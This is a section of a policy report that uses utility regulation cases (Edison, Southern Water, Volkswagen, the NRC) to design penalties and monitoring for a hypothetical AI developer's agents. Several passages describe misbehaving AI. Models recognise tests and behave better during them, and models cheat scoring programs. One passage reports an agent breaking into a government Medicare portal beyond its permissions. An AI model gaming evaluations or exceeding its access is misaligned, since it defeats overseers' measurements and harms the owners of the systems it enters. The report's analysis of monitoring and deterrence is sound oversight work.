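From 1997 to 2003, the electricity company Southern California Edison could gain or lose up to $10 million a year depending on how satisfied its customers were. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) explains the scheme. A survey company phoned customers and asked them to rate Edison's service from 1 to 5, or 5+ if it had delighted them. At first, the target was for 64% of all scores to be 5 or 5+. Edison gained or lost nothing if the result was within three percentage points of the target, and it gained $2 million for each point above that range or lost $2 million for each point below it.

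The survey company was independent, but Edison supplied the phone numbers. Edison's planners, who design new connections, kept customers who might complain out of the survey by leaving the number blank, scrambling its digits or entering a relative's number. Meter readers could exclude customers without falsifying anything, because the survey covered only customers for whom they had pressed a particular button. Planners also told customers that anything below a 5 counted as a failure, which was more or less true. Edison defended this as explaining a confusing scale, but it also raised the scores.

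Edison argued that too few false numbers had reached the survey company to affect the result. The CPUC rejected this because many planners and supervisors had described the practice in interviews. It concluded that most if not all district offices had taken part.

A second incentive rewarded Edison for having few injuries, including those that needed only first aid. The company reported 511 first-aid cases in 1997 and 72 in 2002, while its count of more serious injuries fell from 702 to 299. Minor injuries should be far more common than serious ones. CPUC's staff cited a rule of thumb of 300 minor injuries for every 29 serious ones, which would imply about 3,100 first-aid cases in 2002. The ratio is crude, but anyone comparing the two counts in Edison's filings could have seen that something was wrong.

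Edison's investigators found that team bonuses had discouraged reporting, since an injured worker who spoke up might cost colleagues money. Some supervisors had also tolerated tricks such as recording lost time as holiday. If D ties part of its managers' pay to the count of unauthorised actions, as its contract might require, they will be tempted to under-report too.

The scheme began to come to light in March 2003, when a senior vice president received an anonymous letter. Edison's internal auditors looked into it and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November alleged that managers were involved, and this time Edison hired outside lawyers. It told CPUC in March 2004.

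Edison had to return $48 million in rewards, give up $35 million it had claimed but not yet received, refund $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses, and pay a fine of $30 million. CPUC (2008) put the total at $146 million. The fine could have been about $102 million, but CPUC reduced it because Edison had cooperated so fully after the letters, and CPUC didn't want to discourage other companies from doing the same.

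CPUC declined to add the penalties Edison would have owed if its true results had been bad. Nobody could reconstruct those results, so CPUC thought it too speculative to assume the worst. A company that falsifies its data can thus destroy the evidence of what it owes. D's contract partly avoids this problem by counting every task without a log as an unauthorised action.

### Southern Water

The English water company Southern Water took its own samples of the treated wastewater leaving its plants. If no water was flowing when the sampler arrived, there was no sample, and the plant counted as compliant. Ofwat (2019) found that between 2010 and 2017, staff worked out when the samplers were due and stopped the flow by taking wastewater to another plant by tanker or pumping it round inside the same one.

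The company later reviewed 584 occasions when no water had been flowing. It judged that staff had very probably staged 99 of them and had probably staged another 71. It also corrected its plants' reported compliance for 2015–16, weighted by the population they served, from 100% to 97.4%. The corrected figure alone would have cost it £16.8 million in penalties at the time. Over the whole period, false reporting had saved it about £75 million.

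The Environment Agency, which checks pollution permits, was the first regulator to investigate Southern Water's data, and it alerted Ofwat in December 2016. Ofwat demanded internal documents in June 2017. While collecting them, the company discovered the staged events and hired lawyers, who ran keyword searches on about 3 million emails and attachments. Staff had discussed the methods openly in their emails, and some said that senior managers had pressed them to take part.

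Southern Water agreed to repay customers £91.2 million for the penalties it had avoided, including an amount for the delay. Ofwat also set a penalty of £37.7 million (6.7% of the wastewater business's turnover) for the misconduct. It reduced this to £3 million after the company offered customers further rebates to make up the difference. Southern Water also promised not to pay staff bonuses for personal goals on wastewater compliance in years when the company missed its own targets.

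Ofwat had already fined the company £20.3 million in February 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer service data, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*. The staged events started about two years later.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen built the deception into its diesel cars. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the US from model years 2009 to 2016 had this software.

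*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator (CARB), credits researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation with first raising questions about emissions from Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The first notice covered only the smaller engines, and the second added larger ones from 2014 onwards. Volkswagen then disclosed that all its larger American diesels since 2009 had the software.

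Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, together about $7,300 per car, in addition to separate settlements over the cars themselves. It pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests, so more of those tests would not have exposed the company's cheating. Within a week of its first notice to Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would also screen cars for software designed to cheat the tests.

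### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better because it has recognised a test, its developer can report a misleading score in good faith. This makes evaluation awareness harder to police than Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where investigators could find the software and a court could punish the company.

In experiments in 2025, leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much more often than chance, though less reliably than people could. Some models wrote during tests that they were probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some models behaved worse, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved their scores. Evaluators in 2026 described test recognition as increasingly common.

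The effect can also make a score too harsh. If GPT-6 Astra recognised that AISI's simulation was not real, it might have attacked more readily than it would in a real situation.

Suppose D's agents commit 8 unauthorised actions per million tasks in ordinary use. In a test, they recognise three-quarters of the tasks as artificial and commit none on those. The test will then show about 2 per million, well within D's limit of 5. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but wouldn't bring the test rate closer to the rate in ordinary use.

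Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past tasks, including the untidy files and half-finished instructions that customers supply. They can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in use. The rate at which a model mentions that it is in a test is useful to know, but a regulator shouldn't reward D for reducing it, because D could easily train the model to stop mentioning tests that it might still recognise.

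### What counts as passing

A model can also distort a test by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. How the tester scores such runs can greatly change the model's reported success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 legitimately, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes those runs.

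In 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR cautioned that its measurements of this model weren't robust.

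If a law required stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it applied to Sol would depend on how cheating was scored. The metric's definition should therefore include a rule for scoring cheating, and that rule should probably depend on what the metric is used for. Counting cheating as success is safer when the purpose is to detect dangerous abilities, because a model that can break into the scoring program might break into other things. Cheating should count as failure when a good score earns the developer a reward. For D, cheating that goes outside the task's permissions is also an unauthorised action.

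### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal shows how long a report can take to arrive. The agent gained access in June 2026, and OpenAI discovered this one to three months later, in August. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

OpenAI would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline even if it had made the discovery on the last day of August. It could have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had made the discovery on or after 26 August. But New York's law wasn't yet in effect, and California's probably doesn't cover a break-in that hurt nobody. Both laws also have developers report to state officials, who might not pass the reports on to a foreign government. A reporting duty should therefore require the developer to tell the victim as well.

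A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event doesn't limit how long discovery takes. One solution is to charge developers more for events they are slow to find. But if that charge is too large, a developer that finds an old break-in may prefer to hide it, so the penalty for hiding a break-in has to be far larger than the charge for finding it late.

Late discoveries also affect the monthly count. D must report June's figure by 10 July, so it can't include a June event that it discovers in August. The contract should let D correct the figure later and pay the difference with interest, much as Southern Water did. If D often has to add events months later, that is a sign that its monitoring is weak.

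### The audits that water companies commission

English water companies pay outside firms to check their performance figures before publication. These checks are typically "limited assurance" engagements under ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing information other than accounts. Jacobs' audit of South West Water is one example. The auditor does enough work to say whether anything suggests that the figures are wrong, which is weaker than saying that they are right.

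Jacobs applied 23 tests to each group of figures. Six checked whether the figures were reasonable, twelve whether staff had followed the written method, and five whether the data contained errors. The auditors interviewed the people responsible and traced a sample of entries back to the source data. They graded the risk of misreporting from A to D, and a single bad test determined the overall grade. The figure for repairs to burst mains at first received a D, partly because nobody had formally signed it off. The grade rose to A after the company completed the paperwork and the auditors traced the final data.

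If the auditors can't resolve a serious concern with the staff responsible, they take it to the company's audit committee and board. Ofwat, the regulator, now also expects the auditors to accept a legal duty of care towards it, so that they answer to it as well as to the company that pays them. Thames Water's *Annual Performance Report 2026* (2026) lists outside assurance for some commitments and internal audit for others.

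This kind of audit is good at finding mistakes and disputed definitions. It is much worse at finding falsification, because it mostly checks whether the reported figure matches the company's records. At Southern Water, staff had stopped the flow of water, so an auditor who traced a compliant result back to its source would have found an accurate record that no water was flowing.

It also helps to state how accurate a figure is. Companies have graded their data for Ofwat with a letter for reliability and a number for accuracy. An outside consultant gave Southern Water's 2016 and 2017 spill figures a B4, which means they could be wrong by as much as 25%. If D's count of 62 had the same accuracy, the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 82 and D could owe anything from nothing to $44 million, so the count would be too rough to base a payment on.

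### Six checks

No single check would have caught everything in these cases.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw logs | Honest errors, narrow definitions and altered totals | Events that nobody logged |
| Unannounced tests | Staff who prepare for a known date | Models that recognise a test from its content |
| Monitoring in use | Systems that behave well only in tests | Failures outside the monitored systems |
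| A second independent source | Events missing from the developer's records | Events that neither source can see |
| Whistleblower protection | Deliberate falsification and pressure from managers | Problems that no employee has noticed |
| Larger penalties for false data than for poor results | Nothing directly, but they deter falsification | Honest errors |

Unannounced tests work only if the date stays secret. At Southern Water, lists of upcoming samples circulated among the staff who ran the plants. A regulator testing D's agents should keep the schedule and the questions from the people who train the agents, and could send test tasks through ordinary customer accounts. This prevents D from preparing, although the model may still be able to distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

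Employees were probably the cheapest source of information in the Edison case, but 62% of the company's employees said that fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour. The first letter went to the company, and its own auditors dismissed it. D's employees should therefore be able to report directly to the regulator, with legal protection against being fired for it.

Detecting false data is much more useful when the penalty for it is higher than the penalty for bad results. If hiding an event saves D $2 million and half of all hidden events are discovered, each discovered event has to cost D more than $4 million. The penalties in the two utility cases were too low by this standard. Edison repaid about $81 million and paid a fine of $30 million. If honest figures would have earned it nothing, cheating was profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was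 above 73%. For Southern Water, which avoided £75 million and received a penalty of £37.7 million, the threshold was about 67%. A developer that corrects its own figure before anyone asks should pay only the ordinary rate, or it will have little reason to come forward.

### Estimating what Developer D did not report

Suppose D reports 62 unauthorised actions for a month. The outside services that its agents connect to keep their own records, and these show 40. After comparing the two lists, the regulator finds that 31 actions appear in both. (These numbers are invented, like D's others.)

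D had therefore reported 31 of the 40 actions that the second source found, or 77.5%. If it also caught 77.5% of all the others, its 62 reports are 77.5% of the total:

estimated total = 62 × 40 / 31 = 80

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count how many in a second catch are marked. The two lists for D together contain 71 different actions, so the estimate implies that another 9 are on neither list.

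| Count used | Unauthorised actions | Penalty with a dead band of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| D's own report | 62 | $4 million |
| Actions on either list | 71 | $22 million |
| Estimated total | 80 | $40 million |

The estimate also depends little on how hard D looks. If D halved its monitoring and found only 31 actions, about half as many would appear on both lists, and the estimate would still be about 80. D therefore couldn't reduce its penalty by searching less, which solves one of the main problems with counting reports. The estimate would become less precise, though, and even with the original numbers, chance could easily move it by 9 in either direction.

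The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an action on D's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is often untrue, because both sources tend to find the obvious actions. Suppose there are 120 unauthorised actions, 60 obvious and 60 subtle. D finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and the second source finds 60% and 5%. D would then report 60 actions and the second source 39, with about 33 on both lists. The estimate would be 71, about two-fifths below the true number. If the second source instead mostly finds what D misses, few actions will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

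D could also interfere with the comparison if it saw the second list before reporting. It could add the 9 actions it had left out and report 71. All 40 of the second source's actions would then match, and the estimate would fall from 80 to 71. This would save D $18 million even though it had found none of those 9 actions itself. D should therefore submit its list before it sees the other one.

Matching also needs care, because the two sources may describe the same action differently. If the regulator missed 3 of the 31 matches, the estimate would rise to 89 and the penalty to $58 million. D would have good reason to challenge every mismatch, and might object to paying for 9 actions that nobody has seen. The contract should say in advance whether D pays for the estimate or only for the 71 actions on the lists. A cautious regulator could charge for the 71 and use the estimate to decide where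 to inspect next.

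## What the record of utilities shows

A regulator with accurate figures would know how often Developer D's agents exceed their permissions, but not whether the payments had made any difference. Nobody has run such a scheme for an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from utilities. The studies vary in how well they separate the effect of an incentive from other changes at the same time. All the water companies in England and Wales came under the scheme together, so there are none outside it to compare them with. Researchers could make comparisons in the United States, where states regulated their electricity companies in different ways during the same years, and in Argentina, where some towns privatised their water and others didn't.

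### Water in England and Wales since 2014

Ofwat first attached rewards and penalties to performance commitments in its 2014 price review, which covered 2015 to 2020. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025) tracks the results up to 2023–24. In 2015–20 the average net penalty was only 0.03% of regulated equity, which is the shareholders' stake in a company as Ofwat calculates it. In the next control period it rose to 0.67%, or £6.7 million for a company with £1 billion of equity.

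In that second period, the median company improved on six of 12 key measures and got worse on the other six. Companies also spent 12% more than Ofwat had allowed, partly because energy and labour costs rose faster than inflation.

The table combines figures from Ofwat's *Water Company Performance Report 2024-25* with later figures from the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*, published on 29 October 2026.

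| Measure | 2020–25 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage flooding inside buildings | Better at almost all companies | Down 43% "in recent years" |
| Leakage | Better at most companies | Regulators want further cuts |
| Asset health, such as burst mains | Better across the sector | None in the joint release |
| Supply interruptions | Better at about half of companies | Better overall, though some customers still had long interruptions |
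| Pollution incidents | Up again in 2024 | 2,991 in 2025, of which 84 were serious |
| Customer satisfaction | Lowest since the measure began in 2020–21 | None in the joint release |

The clearest success has been in reducing sewage flooding, which two companies cut by 70% or more, according to Ofwat. Sewage flooding also suits an incentive because households notice it in their homes and know whom to call.

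Pollution is the clearest failure. The median company has had about 30 incidents per 10,000 kilometres of sewer every year since 2015–16. The Environment Agency gives each of the nine large English sewerage companies up to four stars a year for its environmental record. Their total fell from 25 stars in 2023 to 19 in 2024, according to the BBC's *England's water companies get worst ever score over pollution*, and to 16 out of a possible 36 in 2025. The EFRA Committee also complains in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* that frequent low-level pollution goes unpunished even when the damage adds up.

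But some of the apparent decline may come from better measurement. Only 7% of storm overflows, the outlets that release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea, had monitors in 2010, and all of them did by the end of 2023. The Environment Agency says in its release that the latest figures reflect greater scrutiny as much as underlying performance. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty whenever D improved its monitoring, and would need to run the old and new monitoring side by side for a few months before changing the baseline.

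### Healthy figures and ageing pipes

The good results on asset health deserve some suspicion. According to the National Audit Office, companies replaced 0.14% of their water mains a year between 2020 and 2024, although Ofwat had allowed them enough money to replace 0.4%. Replacing the whole network would take about 700 years at the actual rate and 250 years at the funded rate.

A company can neglect its mains like this and still do well on a count of bursts, because an old pipe may last for many years before it breaks. The count is a lagging indicator, and the lag can outlast a price control or a manager's career. The companies aren't solely to blame. Oxera's *A new approach to performance and supervision* (2025) calculates that the regulatory value of the sector's assets rose by about 230% between the 1994 and 2024 price reviews, while allowances for maintaining them rose by only about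 60%.

Ofwat has since added price control deliverables for renewing mains, so a company that doesn't do the work has to return the money. Ofwat added this output requirement because the outcome target didn't stop companies from neglecting the future. D could likewise neglect the future by moving staff from long-term research to reducing the failures that the regulator counts.

It is hard to say how much the incentives achieved, because we can't observe what the companies would have done without them, and rainfall, costs and public anger about sewage all changed in the same years. In 2025, more than ten years after Ofwat designed its outcome incentives, the Office was still recommending that Ofwat evaluate their effect. An AI regulator could make evaluation much easier by phasing its scheme in. For example, it could apply the payments to D's coding agents a year before applying them to D's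 office agents, and see whether the two rates of unauthorised actions diverge.

### Do penalties improve weak companies or drain them?

The UK environment department's *Coverage of Ofwat's annual Water Company Performance Report* (2024) put the water sector's penalty for 2023–24 at £157.6 million. LBC's *Water firms set to return £240m to customers by 2030* reports a draft net penalty of £240 million for 2025–26. Yorkshire Water would pay £75 million and Thames Water £46 million in the first round of bill reductions. The largest rewards would go to Severn Trent and Northumbrian Water. Ofwat must make its final decision by 15 December 2026.

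The total is about 50% higher than two years earlier, but Ofwat also raised most of the incentive rates that can be compared with those of the previous period, so the increase doesn't mean that service has become 50% worse.

The money seems to go in roughly the right direction. The Environment Agency gave Yorkshire and Thames, along with two other companies, a single star for 2025, and Severn Trent was the only company to get four, according to the Liberal Democrat press release *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. The harder issue is what happens to a bad company after it pays.

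Suppose a company needs to spend £100 million on its network and then receives a £30 million penalty. If its shareholders put in another £30 million, the work goes ahead, and the shareholders have good reason to demand better managers. If they refuse, the company does only £70 million of work and will probably miss its targets again.

There is evidence for both possibilities. The companies with the longest supply interruptions in 2019–20 had reduced them by 26% by 2023–24, but they still missed their targets and paid £129 million in penalties over the period. The National Audit Office notes that such penalties reduce returns at the companies that probably most need to spend more. Ofwat expects investors to cover the shortfall, but 10 of the 16 companies didn't earn enough in 2023–24 to cover their interest payments, and three couldn't pay a dividend without Ofwat's permission. Few investors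 would want to put more money into a company in that position.

On the other side, Ofwat's *Common issues on outcomes* argues that the payments align investors' interests with those of customers and the environment. Average dividends did fall, from 9% of equity a year in 2015–20 to 3.5% in 2020–24, but penalties were only one of several reasons. Penalties can also influence only those investors who understand them. Investors told the Office that the price review was hard to follow and that they concentrated on financial measures instead. The review's final methodology ran to more than 60 documents and about 2,000 pages.

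Oxera adds that most companies would lose money on their cost and performance incentives in 2025–30 even if they delivered what they had proposed in response to Ofwat's draft decisions. Such a company would still save money by preventing one more leak, so it would still have an incentive to improve. But it would expect to pay much of the penalty whatever it did, so its investors would want a higher return.

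Penalties therefore seem suitable for companies whose owners have money and want to keep it, but may do more harm than good when a company is nearly insolvent. The government's Independent Water Commission, led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, argued for regulators who know each company well, step in earlier and help failing companies recover. Similarly, *Reforming the water sector* (2026), by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, prefers compulsory turnaround plans to ever larger fines, with a real threat of special administration (a form of insolvency that keeps the water running) for companies that refuse to change.

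This problem is less serious for large AI developers. D could easily pay $24 million out of $20 billion in revenue. The problem remains for a small developer that spends more than it earns. The regulator could let it spend the penalty on an approved safety plan, but only on work that it wouldn't have done anyway, because otherwise the penalty would cost it nothing.

### The appeals and the plan to replace Ofwat

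Five water companies rejected Ofwat's price controls for 2025–30 and took them to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Water PR24 References* (2026), published on 10 March, covers 41 requests about outcomes, most of them for easier targets, lower incentive rates or more protection from losses. The CMA accepted two requests in full and six in part. It estimated that the outcome payments would on balance cost companies less than 0.2% of equity.

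Several of the targets it did change were based on old data. For supply interruptions, it moved the common starting level to the industry median and used the latest results, which made the target easier to meet. These targets were for water pipes, which change very slowly, whereas targets for AI agents could become outdated within months. D's regulator should therefore probably decide in advance which new data can change a target, and when.

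The Authority declined to redesign the system, because a new design would have applied only to the companies that had appealed. It noted the government's view that the incentives had improved outcomes in some cases but had become more complex and made investors' returns more volatile.

The government intends to abolish Ofwat. The final report of the Independent Water Commission, published in July 2025, made 88 recommendations, and the government accepted many of them in a white paper on 20 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*, a single regulator would take over the water work of Ofwat, the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and Natural England. Each company would have its own supervisory team, and a "Performance Improvement Regime" would let the regulator intervene quickly with both help and punishment. Outcome-based regulation would continue, with five-year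 price reviews and simpler performance commitments.

Reform has been slow. When the white paper came out, The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’* reported that Ofwat was unlikely to be formally abolished before 2027. On 5 November 2026, Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds* described powers that a future Water Bill would give mayors. The Liberal Democrats complained on 2 December that the government had not yet published the bill. Ofwat still sets penalties. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wants the new framework in place by 2030.

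The MPs support the single regulator only tentatively, because they worry about regulatory capture. A team that spends years getting to know one company may come to see its problems the way its managers do. The MPs want strict recruitment rules, audits by the environment department and public reasons for decisions. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator would almost inevitably have a team for each one, so it would need similar protections from the start.

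### American electricity, with and without quality standards

The United States provides a better test of what happens when regulators reward savings. *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, 2010) compared 78 large electricity companies between 1993 and 1999. Some had traditional regulation, under which prices follow costs, and others had incentive regulation, such as a price cap. Some incentive schemes also included service quality standards.

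Incentive regulation was associated with significantly longer outages, but not necessarily more frequent ones. Where regulators also set quality standards, those standards offset the increase in length.

It makes sense that outages would get longer before they became more frequent. Suppose a customer loses power 1.5 times a year for 80 minutes each time, or 120 minutes in total. If the company saves money by employing fewer repair crews at night, and the average outage grows to 120 minutes, the yearly total rises to 180 minutes even though the power fails no more often. Cuts to tree trimming or new equipment also save money, but they can take years to cause more failures, and the study covered only seven years.

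A regulator that looked only at the number of outages would have concluded that nothing was wrong. D's regulator could make the same mistake by counting unauthorised actions without measuring how quickly D stops them. If D cut its night-time monitoring staff, an agent might take the same number of unauthorised actions but continue each one for hours longer.

The comparison is stronger than the English evidence because it includes companies without the incentives. But it is not an experiment, because states chose their own rules, and a state that cared enough about reliability to set standards may have protected it in other ways. Companies also supplied much of the data, and Southern California Edison falsified other performance figures in some of the same years.

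The result matters for AI because an unregulated developer is much like an electricity company with a price cap and no quality standards. It keeps every dollar it saves on testing or monitoring, and competition gives it a strong reason to cut those costs. Since that pressure already exists, adding a safety standard is more like what the American regulators did than like creating the pressure.

### Private companies and regulators in developing countries

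Most studies of privatisation measure the combined effect of several changes, although they are often cited as evidence for outcome-based regulation. When a government brings in a private water company, it usually changes the owner or operator, the contract, the targets and the tariff at about the same time, and it may also create a regulator.

The largest comparison of utilities with and without private participation is Gassner, Popov and Pushak (2009), *Does Private Sector Participation Improve Performance in Electricity and Water Distribution?* This World Bank study covered more than 1,200 utilities in 71 developing and transition countries, about 300 of which had private participation. In water, private participation was associated with 12% more residential connections and 41% more hours of service a day than at similar state-owned utilities. In electricity, by the same comparison, bill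 collection rose by 45% and distribution losses fell by 11%. Employment fell by more than a fifth in both sectors. The study found no conclusive evidence that prices generally changed or that investment increased.

These effects are large, but the study doesn't show how much of the companies' improvement came from private owners seeking profit, from targets in their contracts, or from oversight by a regulator.

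*Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) has the most convincing design. In the 1990s Argentina privatised water services in about 30% of its municipalities. The researchers compared changes in child mortality there with changes elsewhere. Child mortality fell by 8% where water services had been privatised, and by 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water can cause, fell significantly, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not. If the municipalities that privatised had been getting richer or building better hospitals, those other deaths should probably have fallen too.

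This is strong evidence that private provision saved lives in Argentina. It is much weaker evidence about regulation, because it compares private operators with public ones. The contracts also didn't all last. The government cancelled the largest concession, in Buenos Aires, in 2006 after years of renegotiation.

For AI, the method Galiani and colleagues used is more useful than their result. They measured child deaths, the outcome people cared about, whereas contracts and regulators typically measure outputs such as connections and hours of service. Nobody has yet shown in a similar way that a lower rate of unauthorised actions in tests leads to fewer crimes or accidents.

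*Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance* (Andrés, Guasch and Azumendi, 2008) comes closest to separating the effects of ownership from those of regulation. It used data on about 250 public and private electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. Having a regulatory agency was associated with better performance whether the company was public or private, and private ownership was separately associated with better performance. The benefits of having a regulator grew as the agency gained experience. Greater agency autonomy, transparency and accountability were also associated with better performance.

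Countries that create good regulators may also have better courts, less corruption and richer customers, so some of the apparent effect of regulation could come from these advantages. A country can also have a good regulator that doesn't set outcome targets. Still, this is the most relevant of the three findings for AI, because frontier developers are already private, so governments can't gain anything by privatising them. It suggests that governments should create the regulator early and not judge it by its first year or two.

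### The Reactor Oversight Process

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to dangerous AI than utilities whose failures, such as leaks and power cuts, are mostly nuisances. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used safety indicators in its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000.

Nuclear plants report about 17 indicators every quarter. These include unplanned emergency shutdowns (scrams), the reliability of backup systems, leaks of reactor coolant, emergency drills and exposure to radiation. The NRC gives each result a colour. For scrams, up to 3 per 7,000 hours of operation is green, more than 3 is white, more than 6 is yellow and more than 25 is red. A reactor with 4 scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours, so its result is white.

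The NRC set the limit between green and white roughly where the worst 5% of plants had performed in the 1990s, so that white would identify unusual plants. It based many of the yellow and red limits on estimates of how much performance at those levels would increase the risk of damage to the reactor's core.

The colours determine how closely the NRC looks at a plant:

| Results | NRC's response |
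|---|---|
| All green | Standard inspections |
| One or two white | An extra inspection to check that the plant has found and fixed the cause |
| Several white, or one yellow | A broader inspection, with more senior NRC managers involved |
| Repeated or more serious problems | A large team examines how the whole plant is run |
| Unacceptable performance | The NRC orders the reactor to shut down or stay shut |

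Inspection findings also receive colours and count in the same way. Plants pay the NRC by the hour for inspectors' time, but they don't pay for each scram or earn a reward for avoiding one. A mistake about a borderline result therefore does much less harm. In D's case, 62 unauthorised actions in a month would lead to an inspector's visit instead of a $4 million payment. If the extra actions turned out to be bad luck, D would have lost a few days of staff time.

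Even so, a threshold can create a bad incentive. Shutting down a reactor is often the safest response when something looks wrong, but an operator who has already done it three times in a year has a reason to hesitate. In the same way, D might hesitate to stop its agents in an emergency if the regulator counted every emergency stop against it.

Indicators cover only part of what can go wrong, so the NRC has kept its inspectors. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) reports that security and emergency preparedness are extremely difficult to measure with numbers, and that inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on standard inspections at a typical plant with two reactors. Some NRC employees also distrusted the new approach. In a survey, 60% of the employees who responded thought that setting priorities by estimated risk would reduce safety margins.

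The NRC doesn't measure a plant's safety culture separately. Richard Meserve, its chairman at the time, argued that it didn't need to, because a bad culture would cause problems that would show up in the indicators or that inspectors would notice. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a serious counterexample. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The leak had gone on for years, and the plant's indicators were green. The NRC's inspectors had missed the danger too, so keeping inspectors doesn't guarantee that such problems will be caught.

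On any given day, the indicators hardly distinguished good plants from bad ones, because almost all results were green. *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (US Government Accountability Office, 2006) found that less than 1% of indicator reports since 2001 had been outside the green range. But it also found that 79 of the 103 plants had been under increased oversight at some point, because of either their indicators or inspection findings. The system as a whole therefore identified differences over several years, although a regulator couldn't have used the colours to rank the plants or divide up a bonus.

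Indicators like these work better as warnings than as a basis for payment. They are also little help in judging how much the system itself improved safety, because it applied to every American plant at once. The system may soon change, since President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise it and reduce "unnecessary burdens".

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Outcome-based rules can fail badly when nobody checks the outcome. May describes how New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed building rules with broad performance objectives. Builders could use any method that met the objectives. The owner chose whether the local authority or a private certifier would confirm that a building complied, and authorities had to accept a private certifier's decision. The act didn't require inspections during construction.

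Builders took the opportunity to use cheaper materials, including a new type of sheet cladding. Rain got in behind it and the buildings began to rot. The problem appeared in the mid-1990s and became a national scandal in 2002. Reports at the time suggested it affected up to 18,000 homes. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the number was about 42,000.

Several parts of the system had failed together. The rules set no clear objective for keeping water out. Neither local authorities nor private certifiers knew how to judge the new materials, official guidance was scarce, and many certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could build where the local authority was lenient or choose a private certifier instead, so authorities and certifiers had a reason to compete by being easy to satisfy.

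No one took responsibility afterwards either. Several large builders went into receivership. Private certifiers needed insurance to operate, and many had to close when insurers withdrew. Owners then sued the local authorities, and taxpayers bore some of the cost.

May doesn't blame the outcome-based approach itself. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar leaks under more detailed rules. But Vancouver stopped builders from using the method until Canada had updated its code, whereas in New Zealand the problem grew for years. Both official inquiries he discusses supported keeping performance-based rules, but with much stronger checks.

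American proposals for licensed AI verifiers share some features of this system, including a broad standard and developers' freedom to choose who checks them. The FRONTIER Act does require the government to approve each verifier's methods, a safeguard New Zealand apparently had in no effective form. But the damage from a bad model could also take years to appear, and by then the verifier may have no money left. This risk strengthens the case for assigning verifiers to developers and for having a public agency test some models itself from the first year.

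### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

Outcome-based regulation of utilities benefited from several conditions that the regulators didn't create. Pipes and reactors change slowly, many similar companies operate them, and customers have to keep paying. The table shows how far AI developers share these conditions and what a regulator could do where they don't.

| Condition | How it helped with utilities | Does it hold for AI developers? | Possible substitute |
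|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Water mains last for decades, so a five-year target stays meaningful | No. A developer may replace its main model several times a year | Define targets by task, not by model, and set dates for reviewing them |
| Frequent events | Thousands of bursts, power cuts and pollution incidents give reliable rates | Yes for ordinary unauthorised actions, no for catastrophes | Pay for the common failures; use inspections and limits on deployment for the rare ones |
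| Comparable firms | There are 16 large water companies and about 100 American reactors | Only partly. There are few frontier developers, and their customers use them differently | Run common tests and compare similar tasks |
| Captive revenue | The regulator can take a penalty out of bills that customers must pay | No. Customers can leave, and no regulator sets the price | Levies, bonds or limits on the number of tasks |
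| Long data series | Ofwat could compare many years of results before it set its latest targets | No. Most figures on agents' behaviour date from 2025 or 2026, and test methods keep changing | Collect data for a year or two before attaching money, and keep some tests unchanged |

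## Enforcing with limited staff and political support

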